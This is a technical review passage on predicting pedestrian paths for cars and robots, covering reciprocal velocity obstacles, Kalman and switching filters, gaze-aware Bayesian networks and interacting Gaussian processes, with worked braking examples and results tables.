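For each moment t, the forbidden relative velocities therefore fill a disc with centre p/t and radius R/t, which shrinks and moves towards zero as t grows. All the discs up to a chosen time window T together form a cone that opens towards B. Its tip is rounded off because very slow approaches do not lead to a collision within the window. The sine of the cone's half-angle is R/|p|, which in the example is 0.5/5.21, giving a half-angle of 5.5°. Adding B's velocity to every point of the cone gives the velocities that A must avoid.

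*FOV-RVO* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad) summarises how the rule for dividing collision avoidance between people evolved. In the original method, each person treats everyone else as passive and does all the avoiding. When two people both follow this rule, they swerve too far, find the way clear and turn back, so they can oscillate. Reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO) have each person make half of the velocity change needed to avoid the collision.

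Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) keeps the equal shares but simplifies the geometry. It finds the smallest change u that moves the relative velocity out of the forbidden set. A may then choose any velocity v that satisfies

(v − (v_A + u/2))·n ≥ 0

where v_A is A's current velocity and n points straight out of the forbidden set at the nearest point of its edge. This condition allows everything on one side of a straight line. With several neighbours, A must stay on the permitted side of several lines, and picks the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one. A computer solves this very quickly.

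### One step for two people head-on

In the example, A walks at (1.3, 0) m/s and B at (−1.3, 0) m/s, so the relative velocity is (2.6, 0) m/s. B's position relative to A is (5.2, 0.3) m. With a 3 s window, the nearest edge of the forbidden set is 0.10 m/s away, almost directly sideways, so u is about (0, −0.10) m/s. A's new velocity is (1.3, −0.05) m/s and B's is (−1.3, 0.05) m/s. Over the next 2 s, each moves 10 cm aside. Their centres pass 0.5 m apart, so the discs just touch.

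The result is less natural when the two are exactly in line and notice each other early. They first enter each other's 3 s window when their bodies are 7.8 m apart, and the smallest change is then to slow down slightly. This change has no sideways component, so they stay in line and both slow down again at the next step. At 2.6 m, each may walk at only 0.43 m/s, a third of the normal speed. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *PORCA*, call this the "freezing pedestrian" problem and point out that real people keep their speed and make a detour. Their version of ORCA adds a penalty for slowing down, which grows as the simulated pedestrian loses patience.

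They tested it on 46 paths from a campus plaza, predicting 3 s ahead, and counted a prediction as a success if its average error was below 0.4 m.

| Model | Successful predictions |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 52% |
| Straight to the goal at constant speed | 67% |
| ORCA | 76% |
| PORCA | 80% |

Every model except constant velocity received the pedestrian's true goal, which is not available to a car. Having the goal accounts for 7 of the 11 extra paths that ORCA predicted correctly. ORCA and PORCA differ by two paths.

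### A pedestrian and a car

ORCA divides the avoidance manoeuvre equally between the two parties, which assumes that each has seen the other and that each can and will give way. Neither assumption is safe in the running example of a car at 50 km/h, 35 m from the crossing point.

Treat the car as a disc with a radius of 1 m. To avoid it, the relative velocity must change by 0.28 m/s, and almost all of that change lies along the pedestrian's own direction of walking. What the model predicts depends on the pedestrian's share:

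| Pedestrian's share | Predicted walking speed | Predicted position when the car arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 m/s | 0.38 m inside the car's path |
| Half | 1.20 m/s | At the edge of the path |
| All | 1.06 m/s | 0.32 m short of the path |

ORCA's half share prevents a collision only if the car makes the other half of the avoidance manoeuvre. A car cannot move sideways as a pedestrian can, and if it keeps its lane, the two still collide. Luo and colleagues therefore increase the pedestrian's share near a vehicle, from half at 1.5 m to 95% at contact. This suits their vehicle, a robot scooter with a top speed of 1 m/s on a plaza full of people who can see it. For a car at 50 km/h, a large share is dangerous, as a strong vehicle force is, because the model would predict that a pedestrian who has not noticed the car will move aside, and the car would not brake.

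The power law gives no better warning. At the last moment when the car can still stop, the force from Karamouzas and colleagues' simulations pushes the pedestrian away from the road at only 0.04 m/s². The force depends on how much the time to collision changes as the pedestrian moves, and at such a high closing speed, moving a few centimetres hardly changes it. The model would therefore predict that even an attentive pedestrian walks into the road.

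Some later versions estimate the share instead of fixing it. *GAMMA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) infers each road user's share, range of attention and intention from past movement. At a crossing without traffic lights, used by cars, buses and pedestrians, its average error over 4.8 s was 0.64 m. Fixing every share at half raised the error to only 0.65 m, while not inferring intention raised it to 0.96 m. An average over ordinary encounters is a poor measure of the error for the rare person who has not noticed the car. Past movement also cannot identify that person in time, because someone about to slow down and someone who has not looked walk the same way until one of them reacts.

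Gaze gives earlier evidence. Zabolotnii and colleagues tested their RVO predictor on recordings from Tartu, estimating the direction of each person's head from camera images. If another pedestrian is outside a person's 120° field of view, the predictor gives that person no responsibility for avoiding the collision and gives the other pedestrian all of it. The researchers leave cars out of this rule, arguing that people who obey the traffic rules cannot be held responsible for avoiding a large vehicle. Some models treat whether a pedestrian has seen the car as a hidden state and estimate it.

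Shared avoidance is most useful to a vehicle moving slowly through a crowd. In simulations with 150 pedestrians, Luo and colleagues' scooter took 74 s to reach its goal when its planner used PORCA and 105 s when the planner assumed people would walk straight to their goals. Neither version hit anyone. But the simulated pedestrians also followed PORCA, so the planner's model of them was guaranteed to be right. In tests on a real plaza, the scooter avoided everyone while moving slowly enough to stop almost immediately.

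For emergency braking, the cautious choice is to set the pedestrian's share of the avoidance to zero. The prediction then matches the constant-velocity model's, and the car brakes for anyone on a collision course.

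## Kalman filters and models that switch between walking and stopping

The constant-velocity model needs a velocity, but cameras and lidar mostly provide positions, each with an error of several centimetres or more. A Kalman filter estimates the velocity from these positions and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is. In 2014 it was the most popular method for tracking pedestrians from vehicles, according to Kooij and colleagues.

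### Predicting and correcting

The filter's state is its estimate of the pedestrian's position x and velocity v, here only along the road. The filter also stores the variances (squared standard deviations) σx² and σv² of these estimates and their covariance c, which measures how errors in the two vary together. It runs two steps for every new camera frame.

The predict step moves the pedestrian forward by the time Δt between frames and increases the variance of the position:

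x⁻ = x + v·Δt

s² = σx² + 2c·Δt + σv²·Δt² + q

The term q, the process noise, allows for people not walking perfectly evenly. The update step then moves the predicted position x⁻ part of the way towards the measured position z:

x = x⁻ + K·(z − x⁻), with K = s²/(s² + r²)

Here r is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 10 cm and the measurement by 20 cm. K is then 0.2, so if the detector places the pedestrian 15 cm ahead of the prediction, the estimate moves forward 3 cm. Its uncertainty falls to 9 cm. The filter also raises the estimated velocity, because a pedestrian who is further along than predicted is probably walking faster than estimated.

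At 16 frames a second, with independent position errors of 20 cm, a velocity calculated from two successive positions is uncertain by 4.5 m/s. A filter that tracks a steady walker for one second can reduce this to about 0.17 m/s.

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a study of robot navigation, shows how much this matters by comparing predictors that receive positions measured with a single camera. The table gives their root mean square error on Zara01, a recording of a street. This measure weights large errors more heavily than the ADE does.

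| Predictor | 0.4 s ahead | 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.64 m | 1.46 m |
| Constant velocity without a filter | 0.88 m | 2.63 m |
| Person stays at the last measured position | 0.74 m | 2.36 m |
| Constant velocity from hand-labelled positions | 0.05 m | 0.39 m |

Without the filter, the constant-velocity model was worse than assuming that everyone stands still. Most of the filter's error also came from the measurements, since the constant-velocity assumption was off by only 0.39 m when it started from accurate positions. Judging distance with one camera is difficult, so a car with lidar or a stereo camera should do better. The researchers did not train a neural network, arguing that it could not remove measurement noise that the filter already absorbs.

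### Running ahead without measurements

To predict further ahead, the filter repeats the predict step without any updates, and the uncertainty grows. In the braking example, the pedestrian is expected to enter the car's path after 2.24 s. If the velocity is uncertain by 0.2 m/s, this alone makes the position uncertain by 0.2 × 2.24 = 0.45 m then. Process noise and the error in the starting position add to this uncertainty.

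A planner can convert this uncertainty into a probability of collision. The pedestrian is predicted to be 0.38 m inside the car's path when the car arrives. At the start of the example, the car is 2.52 s away, so the standard deviation of the predicted position is 0.50 m and the probability that the pedestrian will be in the path is 77%. At 1.15 s, the last moment it can brake in time, the car is 1.37 s away and the probability has risen to 92%.

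Both figures are for a pedestrian who keeps walking. An engineer can allow for a stop by increasing the process noise, but this spreads the prediction equally in both directions, so it makes sprinting into the road as likely as stopping at the kerb.

### Switching between walking and standing

A switching model has several modes of movement and estimates the probability of each. The simplest version has a walking mode with constant velocity and a standing mode with zero velocity. Schneider and Gavrila (2013), in *Pedestrian Path Prediction with Recursive Bayesian Filters*, combined modes with constant velocity, constant acceleration and constant turning. They tested them on people who crossed, stopped, started walking or turned into the road, predicting less than 2 s ahead.

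The pedestrian may switch modes in each frame with a certain probability. Following every possible sequence of modes is impractical, because two modes and 16 frames give 65,536 sequences. The interacting multiple model (IMM) filter instead runs one Kalman filter per mode. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) attributes the IMM filter to Blom and Bar-Shalom and uses it to label recorded drives for training a neural network.

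*Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) describes the filter's cycle. First, each mode's filter starts from a mixture of all the previous estimates, weighted by how likely a switch into that mode is. Each filter then predicts and updates as usual, and the IMM calculates how well its prediction matched the new measurement. This likelihood L changes the probability μ of mode j:

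new μⱼ ∝ Lⱼ · Σᵢ pᵢⱼ·μᵢ

The engineer sets in advance pᵢⱼ, the probability of switching from mode i to mode j. Finally, the IMM averages the estimates, weighting them by the updated mode probabilities.

The filter uses only past positions, so the mode probabilities change only after the stop has begun. Suppose the pedestrian in the example stops instantly, the camera records 16 frames a second with errors of 20 cm, and the switching probability is 1% per frame. After one frame the walking mode's prediction is off by only 8 cm, well within the measurement error. The standing mode becomes more likely than the walking mode after about five frames, or 0.3 s, during which the car travels 4.3 m. With errors of 10 cm, this takes about three frames.

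A higher switching probability shortens the delay but creates false stops. At 10% per frame, the standing mode becomes more probable than the walking mode after about four frames instead of five, but the model also predicts that 90% of people walking steadily towards the road will have stopped 1.37 s later. At 1%, it predicts that 20% will have stopped. It spreads these stops evenly along the path, including the middle of the road, because the switching probability is the same everywhere.

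### Adding what the pedestrian has seen

Kooij and colleagues made the switching probability depend on the situation. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, in which probability tables describe how variables influence each other within a frame and from one frame to the next. Three hidden variables, each true or false, control the switch between walking and standing.

| Hidden variable | Measurement | How the car obtains it |
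|---|---|---|
| Has seen the vehicle | Head orientation | Eight classifiers, one for every 45° of direction, applied to an image of the head |
| Situation critical | Smallest distance between car and pedestrian if both keep their velocity | Current positions and velocities |
| At the kerb | Distance from the pedestrian to the kerb | Line detection in the camera image, guided by a map |

A fourth variable records whether the pedestrian is looking at the car now, which the researchers defined as having the head turned to within 45° of the camera. Once the pedestrian has looked, "has seen the vehicle" stays true. The measurement for the critical-situation variable is the distance of closest approach, which Pellegrini and colleagues also used in Linear Trajectory Avoidance.

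Each combination of the three variables has its own switching probabilities, which Kooij and colleagues estimated by counting switches in labelled recordings. People in these recordings stopped only at the kerb, in a critical situation, after seeing the car, so the model assigns a high probability to stopping only when all three variables are true. The variables are also uncertain. If the head images make it 80% likely that the pedestrian has seen the car, the model predicts roughly an 80% chance that the pedestrian will stop at the kerb and a 20% chance that they will cross.

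To predict a second ahead, the model repeats the predict step 16 times and calculates the distance to the kerb at each predicted position. It can therefore predict a stop before it begins, and where it will happen. If someone reaches the kerb without slowing down, the model also lowers the probability that they have seen the car.

### The test and its results

Kooij and colleagues recorded 58 sequences at 16 frames a second with a stereo camera behind a car's windscreen. Four male pedestrians, none of them in danger, walked towards the road at eight places, following instructions about whether to look at the car and whether to stop. The researchers tested the model on each sequence after training it on the others.

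They scored each model by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the pedestrian's true position 1 s ahead. Higher scores are better, and a difference of 0.7 means the density was about twice as high. The scores are averages over the last second before the pedestrian reached the kerb.

| Situation | All three variables | Seen and critical | Seen only | Critical only | Switching model, no context | Kalman filter |
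|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not critical, car not seen, crosses | −0.61 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.59 | −0.59 | −1.90 |
| Not critical, car seen, crosses | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.93 |
| Critical, car not seen, crosses | −0.48 | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.59 | −0.33 | −1.88 |
| Critical, car seen, stops | −0.33 | −0.70 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −1.26 | −1.88 |
| Critical, car seen, crosses anyway | −0.90 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −1.88 |

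The Kalman filter scores badly everywhere because its prediction is spread so widely. The full model's advantage over plain switching comes entirely from the fourth row, in which the pedestrian stops. In these sequences, it gave the true position a density 2.5 times as high as the switching model did. Its prediction error was also up to 0.39 m smaller, with the largest difference one frame after the person stopped. Information about the kerb's position accounted for up to 0.16 m of this reduction. The plain switching model usually assigned a higher probability to standing than to walking only after the person had reached the kerb, while the full model predicted the stop a few frames earlier.

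In the third row, where the pedestrian has not seen the car and walks into its path, the full model did slightly worse than switching without context. Some head images were ambiguous, so the model allowed that the person might have seen the car and would stop. The results suggest that context mainly prevents unnecessary braking and does not make the car brake earlier for an inattentive pedestrian.

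The full model took 200 ms per frame on an ordinary computer of the time, compared with 70 ms for the switching model and 60 ms for the Kalman filter. Detecting the person took about 60 ms in each case, and the full model needed another 100 ms to find the head's direction and the kerb. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in 200 ms, which in the example is about a sixth of the 16 m it has to spare. The Kalman filter's arithmetic took 0.4 ms. Keller and Gavrila (2014), in *Will the Pedestrian Cross?*, had compared filters with more accurate but far slower methods, including Gaussian processes. Kooij and colleagues' model slightly outperformed one of these methods, which matches a pedestrian to a database of recorded paths, in less than a third of the time.

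### People who see the car and cross anyway

In the last row of the table, the pedestrian sees the car on a collision course and crosses anyway. Kooij and colleagues left this case out of the training data, and the full model assigned the true position less than half the probability density that the plain switching model did. They consider the low score useful because a system could use it to detect the unusual behaviour and fall back on a simpler model.

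That fallback may come too late. In the example, if the car predicts that the pedestrian will stop and corrects the prediction only when they reach the kerb, it hits them at about 31 km/h.

More accurate sensing of head direction makes the problem worse. When Kooij and colleagues replaced the head detector with hand-labelled head directions, the score for unaware pedestrians in critical situations improved from −0.48 to −0.32, but the score for people who saw the car and crossed fell from −0.90 to −3.67. The model gives stopping a higher probability when there is stronger evidence that the pedestrian has looked. An emergency braking system should therefore brake even when the model gives crossing only a modest probability. A planner could rely more on the same probabilities when deciding how early to slow down, since it can still brake hard later.

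### Watching the driver as well

In a car with a human driver, the risk also depends on whether the driver has noticed the pedestrian. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) adds a second half to the network to represent the car, which can switch between driving and braking. A camera system tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the model treats the driver as aware once they have looked in the pedestrian's direction. A driver who is aware of an inattentive pedestrian will probably brake near the crossing point. The two halves of the network share a variable for whether the car and the pedestrian are on a collision course.

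The researchers staged 93 encounters on two empty roads with four drivers and four pedestrians, at a target speed of 20 km/h. In the collision cases, the car actually stopped in time, and they replaced the end of its recorded path with one at constant speed. They then measured the share of collisions each model predicted when they allowed false alarms in 1% of the cases without a collision.

Up to 0.75 s ahead, every version with context predicted nearly all of the collisions. At 1.5 s, the model with only the pedestrian's context predicted 18% of them, and the model that also used the driver's gaze predicted 27%. At 2 s, the share fell to about 10%. With the example's reaction time and braking, a car at 20 km/h must decide 0.85 s before the collision, close to the range where the predictions were reliable. At 50 km/h it must decide 1.37 s before, when the models missed many collisions.

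Information about the driver did not improve the predicted pedestrian path. Roth and colleagues suspect that the shared variable links the two people too weakly, or that noisy measurements and the small dataset hide the effect. Tracking the eyes also worked no better than tracking the head. The driver's half of the model matters less for an automated car, because the planner already has the car's braking plan.

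When pedestrians kept walking, a plain Kalman filter had the smallest distance error, 65 cm at 1.5 s. Roth and colleagues reported these moments separately from those in which pedestrians changed speed, because continued walking is far more common and an overall average would have favoured the simplest model.

### Hand-built causes compared with a trained network

Roth and colleagues chose a dynamic Bayesian network over a neural network partly because it has few parameters to fit and so should need less data. They also wanted engineers to be able to inspect how the model reached a prediction. After a wrong prediction, engineers can check whether the model wrongly inferred that the pedestrian had seen the car or overestimated the distance to the kerb.

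Kooij, Flohr and colleagues (2019), in *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics*, adapted the model to cyclists who may turn left in front of a car, using a raised arm as a cue in place of the pedestrian's glance. To test these advantages on cyclists, Pool, Kooij and Gavrila (2021), in *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models*, trained this model and a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, on the same 51 recordings with the same cues.

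In this test, average errors one second ahead were similar, at 23 to 39 cm for the hand-built Bayesian network and 31 to 34 cm for the neural network. The neural network had clearly better log-likelihoods and was faster, at 4 ms per frame against 10 ms. It also managed with little data. Unusual behaviour was a problem for the neural network too. Its log-likelihood fell from 0.81 to −11.48 when cyclists behaved inconsistently with the cues, for example by turning without raising an arm in front of an approaching car.

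The clearest remaining advantage of a hand-built model is that people can read it, but someone has to choose its variables and normally label them frame by frame, which Pool and colleagues call laborious and often ambiguous. They instead set the starting values by judgement and let training adjust them. Kooij and colleagues' network has five variables with two values each, which gives 32 combinations, and each additional yes-or-no variable, such as a traffic light, doubles that number. Later neural networks learn from images of a person's pose and gaze whether that person intends to cross, so nobody has to choose the variables.

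The staged recordings are a more serious weakness. The pedestrians stopped or crossed because the researchers had told them to, so the rule that a person who has seen the car will stop comes partly from the instructions. The model also assumes that the car has the right of way. At a zebra crossing, people often walk out in front of cars they have seen because they expect the driver to give way, so looking at the car makes them more likely to cross. Roth and colleagues call for tests on large sets of ordinary traffic, which could show how often people look at an approaching car and cross anyway.

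## Gaussian processes, for one pedestrian and for a crowd

A Kalman filter predicts from its latest estimate of position and speed, so a pedestrian's earlier movement matters only through that estimate. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole paths. It specifies how strongly the position at any moment depends on the position at any other, and gives a mean and an uncertainty for every moment. Researchers have used Gaussian processes to predict one pedestrian's body movements about a second ahead and how a robot and a crowd will move around each other.

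### Regression on a path

A Gaussian process treats the position at each moment as a random variable, and any selection of these variables has a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. The mean function is the path expected before any measurement, and the kernel k(t, t′) is the covariance between the positions at times t and t′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(t, t′) = s²·exp(−(t − t′)²/2ℓ²)

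Here s, the prior spread, is the standard deviation of the position before any measurement. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart in time two positions can be and still be strongly correlated.

Regression updates this distribution with measurements. Let z be the list of measured deviations from the mean function, and r the standard deviation of the measurement error. The prediction for time t is then

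mean = kᵀ·(K + r²I)⁻¹·z

variance = k(t, t) − kᵀ·(K + r²I)⁻¹·k

K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measurement times, I is the identity matrix, and k is the column vector of kernel values between t and each measurement time.

Suppose the mean function describes walking in a straight line at constant speed, the prior spread is 0.5 m and the length scale is 1 s. One exact measurement puts the pedestrian 0.1 m ahead of the position the mean function predicts.

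| Time after the measurement | Mean deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.09 m | 0.24 m |
| 1 s | 0.06 m | 0.40 m |
| 2 s | 0.01 m | 0.50 m |

After two seconds the prediction has almost returned to the prior. Its spread levels off at 0.5 m, whereas a Kalman filter's keeps growing. In the braking example, the car must decide 1.37 s before the collision. If the pedestrian is exactly on the line at that moment, the spread at the time of collision is 0.46 m and the probability that they will be in the car's path is 80%. The Kalman filter in the previous section gave 92%. The probabilities differ because the two methods assume different spreads, not because either has more information about the pedestrian.

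Further measurements reveal a trend. If the pedestrian was exactly on the line half a second before the 0.1 m measurement, they are probably speeding up. The mean predicted deviation one second ahead rises to 0.14 m, and the spread falls to 0.33 m.

The calculation can include a destination in the same way, as a measurement at a future time. If the pedestrian in the table is certain to be back on the line after 2 s, the spread at 1 s falls from 0.40 m to 0.30 m. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, used this method to predict the movement of people in a cafeteria, giving each destination a measurement error to represent its uncertainty.

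Trautman rejected the squared exponential kernel because the paths it describes curve too strongly. The cafeteria model instead summed a linear kernel for the straight lines that people mostly walk, a Matérn kernel for gentle curves, and a noise kernel for the sensor. Training set their four parameters to maximise the probability of recorded paths under the model.

The main drawback is the computation needed to invert the matrix, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. One second of positions at 16 frames a second gives a 16 by 16 matrix, which a computer inverts almost instantly. A matrix for 300,000 recorded poses would take about 700 gigabytes just to store.

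### Rolling a walking body forward

A person about to start walking moves a knee before the body moves forward. A predictor that receives body poses could therefore react earlier than one that receives only positions. Because a pose consists of many numbers, a Gaussian process dynamical model compresses it into a few hidden dimensions, in which a walking cycle becomes a smooth curve.

The model combines two regressions. One predicts the next hidden position from the current one, x:

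next x = Xₙᵀ·K_X⁻¹·k_X(x)

The other reconstructs the pose from the hidden position:

pose = Yᵀ·K_Y⁻¹·k_Y(x)

Y contains the recorded poses, and Xₙ contains the hidden position that followed each one in training. Because the hidden positions are unmeasured, the training algorithm chooses them together with the kernel parameters so that both regressions fit the recording. To predict a second ahead, the program repeats the first step once per frame and converts the resulting hidden positions into poses.

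Keller and Gavrila's *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* tested such models on stereo video, filmed from a vehicle, of pedestrians who either crossed or stopped at the kerb. They trained one model on walking and another on stopping. The input included optical flow, the movement of each part of the image between frames. They compared this method and one that matches a pedestrian to recorded paths with two filters that used only positions, a Kalman filter and a switching filter.

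All four methods performed similarly while people kept walking. Around the moment people stopped, the two richer methods were 10 to 50 cm more accurate when predicting up to 0.77 s ahead. That is a large improvement, but with the example's reaction time and braking, a 0.77 s prediction gives a car enough time to stop only at speeds up to about 16 km/h.

### Four activities in motion-capture data

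Quintero, Parra and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*, divided movement into standing, starting, walking and stopping. They used Carnegie Mellon University recordings of 31 people, in which cameras tracked 41 points on the body 120 times a second, giving 302,470 poses. They trained a separate model on each of more than a thousand short sequences, which kept the matrices small. A single model for all activities would have predicted less accurately.

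For each new pose, a hidden Markov model estimates the activity. It combines the pose's similarity to the recorded ones with the probability of each change of activity, so a person can switch from walking to stopping but not to starting. The program then finds the most similar recorded pose for that activity, adjusts the hidden position to fit the new pose better, and runs that sequence's model forward in time. The method needs only two successive frames, which would help when a person suddenly appears from behind a parked car.

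The classifier identified 95% of poses correctly when it used 11 points on the shoulders and legs, and 91% when it used all 41. Including the arms apparently made it less accurate. But two thirds of the poses showed walking, which makes a high overall score easier to reach. Stopping made up only 1.3% of the poses, and the classifier recognised about half of those.

Quintero and colleagues detected when a pedestrian started walking with 80% accuracy, 125 ms after the knee first moved, and when one stopped with 70% accuracy, 58 ms before the last foot landed. The table shows the mean errors of predictions one second ahead, made at different times around these two events.

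| When the program made the prediction | Person starts walking | Person comes to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s before the event | 0.04 m | 0.24 m |
| 0.5 s before | 0.14 m | 0.46 m |
| At the event | 0.33 m | 0.24 m |
| 0.5 s after | 0.30 m | 0.06 m |
| 1 s after | 0.16 m | 0.18 m |

The 4 cm error a second before starting is small because the person barely moves during that second. At the start itself, the error is 33 cm, while people move only 47 cm on average in the following second, so the model misses most of the movement. Predictions of a stop are worst half a second before it, when the classifier usually still detects walking. Quintero and colleagues compared these errors with published results, but the comparison is weak because the recordings and the definitions of stopping differ.

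In the braking example, suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, 1 m from the car's path. If they cover 0.47 m in the first second and then walk at 1.34 m/s, they enter the path after about 1.4 s. If the system detects that they have started walking after 125 ms, it has almost 1.3 s left. That is enough for a car to stop from about 44 km/h, even if it would otherwise have reached the crossing point just as the pedestrian entered its path.

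Detecting a stop is less useful. The pedestrian in the example would reach the kerb 0.34 s after the car's last chance to brake, so detecting the stop 58 ms in advance is about 0.3 s too late. The car would have to brake even though the pedestrian was about to stop.

These results come from nearly ideal data. Quintero and colleagues tried one stereo camera sequence in which a person stopped and started again on a zebra crossing. The classifier missed the beginning of the stop, and the sideways error in predictions one second ahead was 0.45 m. The larger recordings contained only people moving straight across the sensor's view, and the researchers call for data on children and older people.

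The program was also slow, taking 0.67 s per pose on average. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m, more than half of the 16 m it has to spare in the example. The program in the same group's earlier paper, *Pedestrian Intention and Pose Prediction through Dynamical Models and Behaviour Classification*, took about 5 s, and the paper identified the inversion of kernel matrices as the slowest step. Both programs ran in MATLAB on an ordinary processor, so faster code could shorten these times considerably.

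### The freezing robot problem

Predicting each person's path independently leaves out how people react to one another. In a dense crowd, a planner that relies on such predictions may find every path unsafe and stop, or make a needless and sometimes dangerous detour. Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 and named it the freezing robot problem.

One explanation is that the uncertainty grows too quickly. Suppose a robot is to pass midway between two people whose centres are 2 m apart, and must stay 0.5 m from each. If the standard deviation of each person's sideways position is 0.1 m, the gap is safe. If it is 0.5 m, there is a 29% chance that at least one person will be too close. Some planners therefore used more accurate models of individuals or limited the predicted uncertainty.

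Trautman argued that this treats the wrong cause. Such a planner minimises an expected cost,

J = ∫ c(robot's path, people's paths)·p(people's paths)

where c penalises long routes and collisions. If the planner knew everyone's future path exactly, J would simply be the cost of the best route between those paths. In a fixed area, each additional person takes up space, so that cost rises, and in a dense enough crowd no safe route remains. Uncertainty only makes this worse. In the example, if the two people's centres are 0.9 m apart, the robot cannot pass between them even with perfect predictions.

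People do get through such crowds, because others move aside for them. Trautman concluded that the mistake is to assume people will walk the same paths whatever the robot does. The argument is convincing for a robot that has to keep moving, but a robot that can wait may find a route once the crowd thins.

### Coupling the robot and the crowd

An interacting Gaussian process treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts from a separate distribution over paths for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them by a term ψ that makes close encounters unlikely:

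p(all paths) ∝ ψ · p(robot's path) · p(path 1) · … · p(path n)

For every pair and every time step, ψ contains the factor

1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h the distance they normally keep, and α the strength of the effect, between 0.9 and 0.99 in Trautman's tests. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 at zero distance, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at distance 2h. Five successive steps at distance h therefore multiply a set of paths' probability by about 0.01.

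The formula resembles the distance-based repulsion in a social force model, and Trautman credits Helbing and Molnár with the underlying idea. But ψ changes the probabilities of complete paths instead of pushing people at each moment, so people can make room well before the robot arrives.

The resulting distribution is no longer normal, because two people who meet head-on may pass on either side. Trautman therefore approximated it by sampling:

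1. The program draws one path at random for each person and one for the robot, from their separate distributions.
2. It gives this set of paths a weight equal to ψ. No other factor is needed, because the separate probabilities have already determined how often each path comes up.
3. After drawing many sets, it chooses the most probable one and moves the robot to the next position on its path.
4. It repeats the calculation with new measurements, about ten times a second.

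Suppose the robot and a person move straight towards each other, and each one's sideways position when they meet has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Without ψ, the probability that they pass within 0.5 m of each other is 52%. With ψ applied only at the moment they meet, using h = 0.5 m and α = 0.99, the probability falls to 18%. The most likely gap is then 0.74 m, on either side. Because both positions are equally uncertain, the robot and the person are each expected to move aside by half of the gap.

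Trautman also built a version for uncertain destinations. It used recordings from the cafeteria to identify places where people often stood, such as the pizza station and the soda fountain, and to estimate how often and how quickly people moved from one to another. The predictor then weighted each possible destination by how well that destination explained the person's path so far.

### Lunch hour in the cafeteria

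Trautman tested the method in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a sun hat and a tablet for a face had to travel 6 m through the crowd at up to 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and signs at the entrances warned them about the robot. Trautman stopped the robot and counted the run as unsafe if it came within 1 m of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision.

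Of the 488 runs, 126 used independent predictions, 89 used interacting Gaussian processes and 108 used the version for several destinations. Another 80 used a reactive planner that only adjusted its speed along a straight line, and 85 used human drivers. The table shows how often the first three were unsafe. The planners did not face the same crowds, so the last column corrects for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each density to the densities that the independent planner met.

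| Planner | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at the same mix of densities |
|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting, one destination | 28% | 42% |
| Interacting, several destinations | 19% | 32% |

Correcting for crowd density matters because the interacting planners had more of their runs in thin crowds. Trautman reports that independent planning was unsafe more than three times as often as the best interacting planner. At equal densities the ratio is about two, which is still a clear advantage. There were few runs in the densest crowds, and the best planner failed in all five of its runs in the two densest groups.

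The independent planner was already unsafe in more than half of its runs at 0.3 people per square metre. It often routed the robot along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. The reactive planner never completed a run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre, because it waited until the crowd thinned out.

The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), concludes that the best planner performed comparably with human drivers at crowd densities up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre. This conclusion is based on the travel times of completed runs. The human drivers were safer, since none of their runs needed an emergency stop.

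Trautman decided when to stop the robot in every run and knew which planner was in control. He also walked a few metres behind the robot, which may have influenced how people reacted. These problems applied to all planners, but the evidence would have been stronger if the person stopping the robot had not known which one was running.

Trautman also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, the predecessor of ORCA. Noise in the tracking made the robot behave erratically, and the robot sometimes did not respond to a single person walking straight towards it. Smoothing the tracks with a Kalman filter did not help, so Trautman left reciprocal velocity obstacles out of the experiment.

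### Optimising instead of sampling

Random sampling becomes inefficient as the crowd grows, because few of the random sets contain compatible paths. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017) estimates that the number of samples needed grows as 2^(2nT) for n people and T time steps, which is about 10³⁰ for five people and ten steps. If the planner considers only whether the robot passes each person on the left or the right, the number is 2ⁿ, or 32 for five people.

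In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) replaced the sampling with an optimisation that starts from the expected paths and adjusts them all together. It rewards keeping the robot's path apart from the others and penalises moving anyone away from their own expected path. The penalty is smaller for people whose paths are more uncertain, because Trautman and Patel interpret uncertainty as willingness to compromise. They also removed the hand-set distance h, arguing that the Gaussian processes already determine how far each path can bend.

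They tested the method on a busy part of the ETH recordings from Zürich, with 150 pedestrians. In each test they removed one pedestrian and gave the planner that person's start and destination. The table covers the first 181 of the 242 tests, which used paths of about 10 m. The other 61 used complete paths.

| Planner | Came within 0.21 m of someone | Path over 25% longer than the person's | Time per plan |
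|---|---|---|---|
| The person removed from the recording | 0% | – | – |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, optimised | 5% | 1% | 0.2 s |
| Same, but with straight-line predictions for people | 8% | 8% | 0.14 s |
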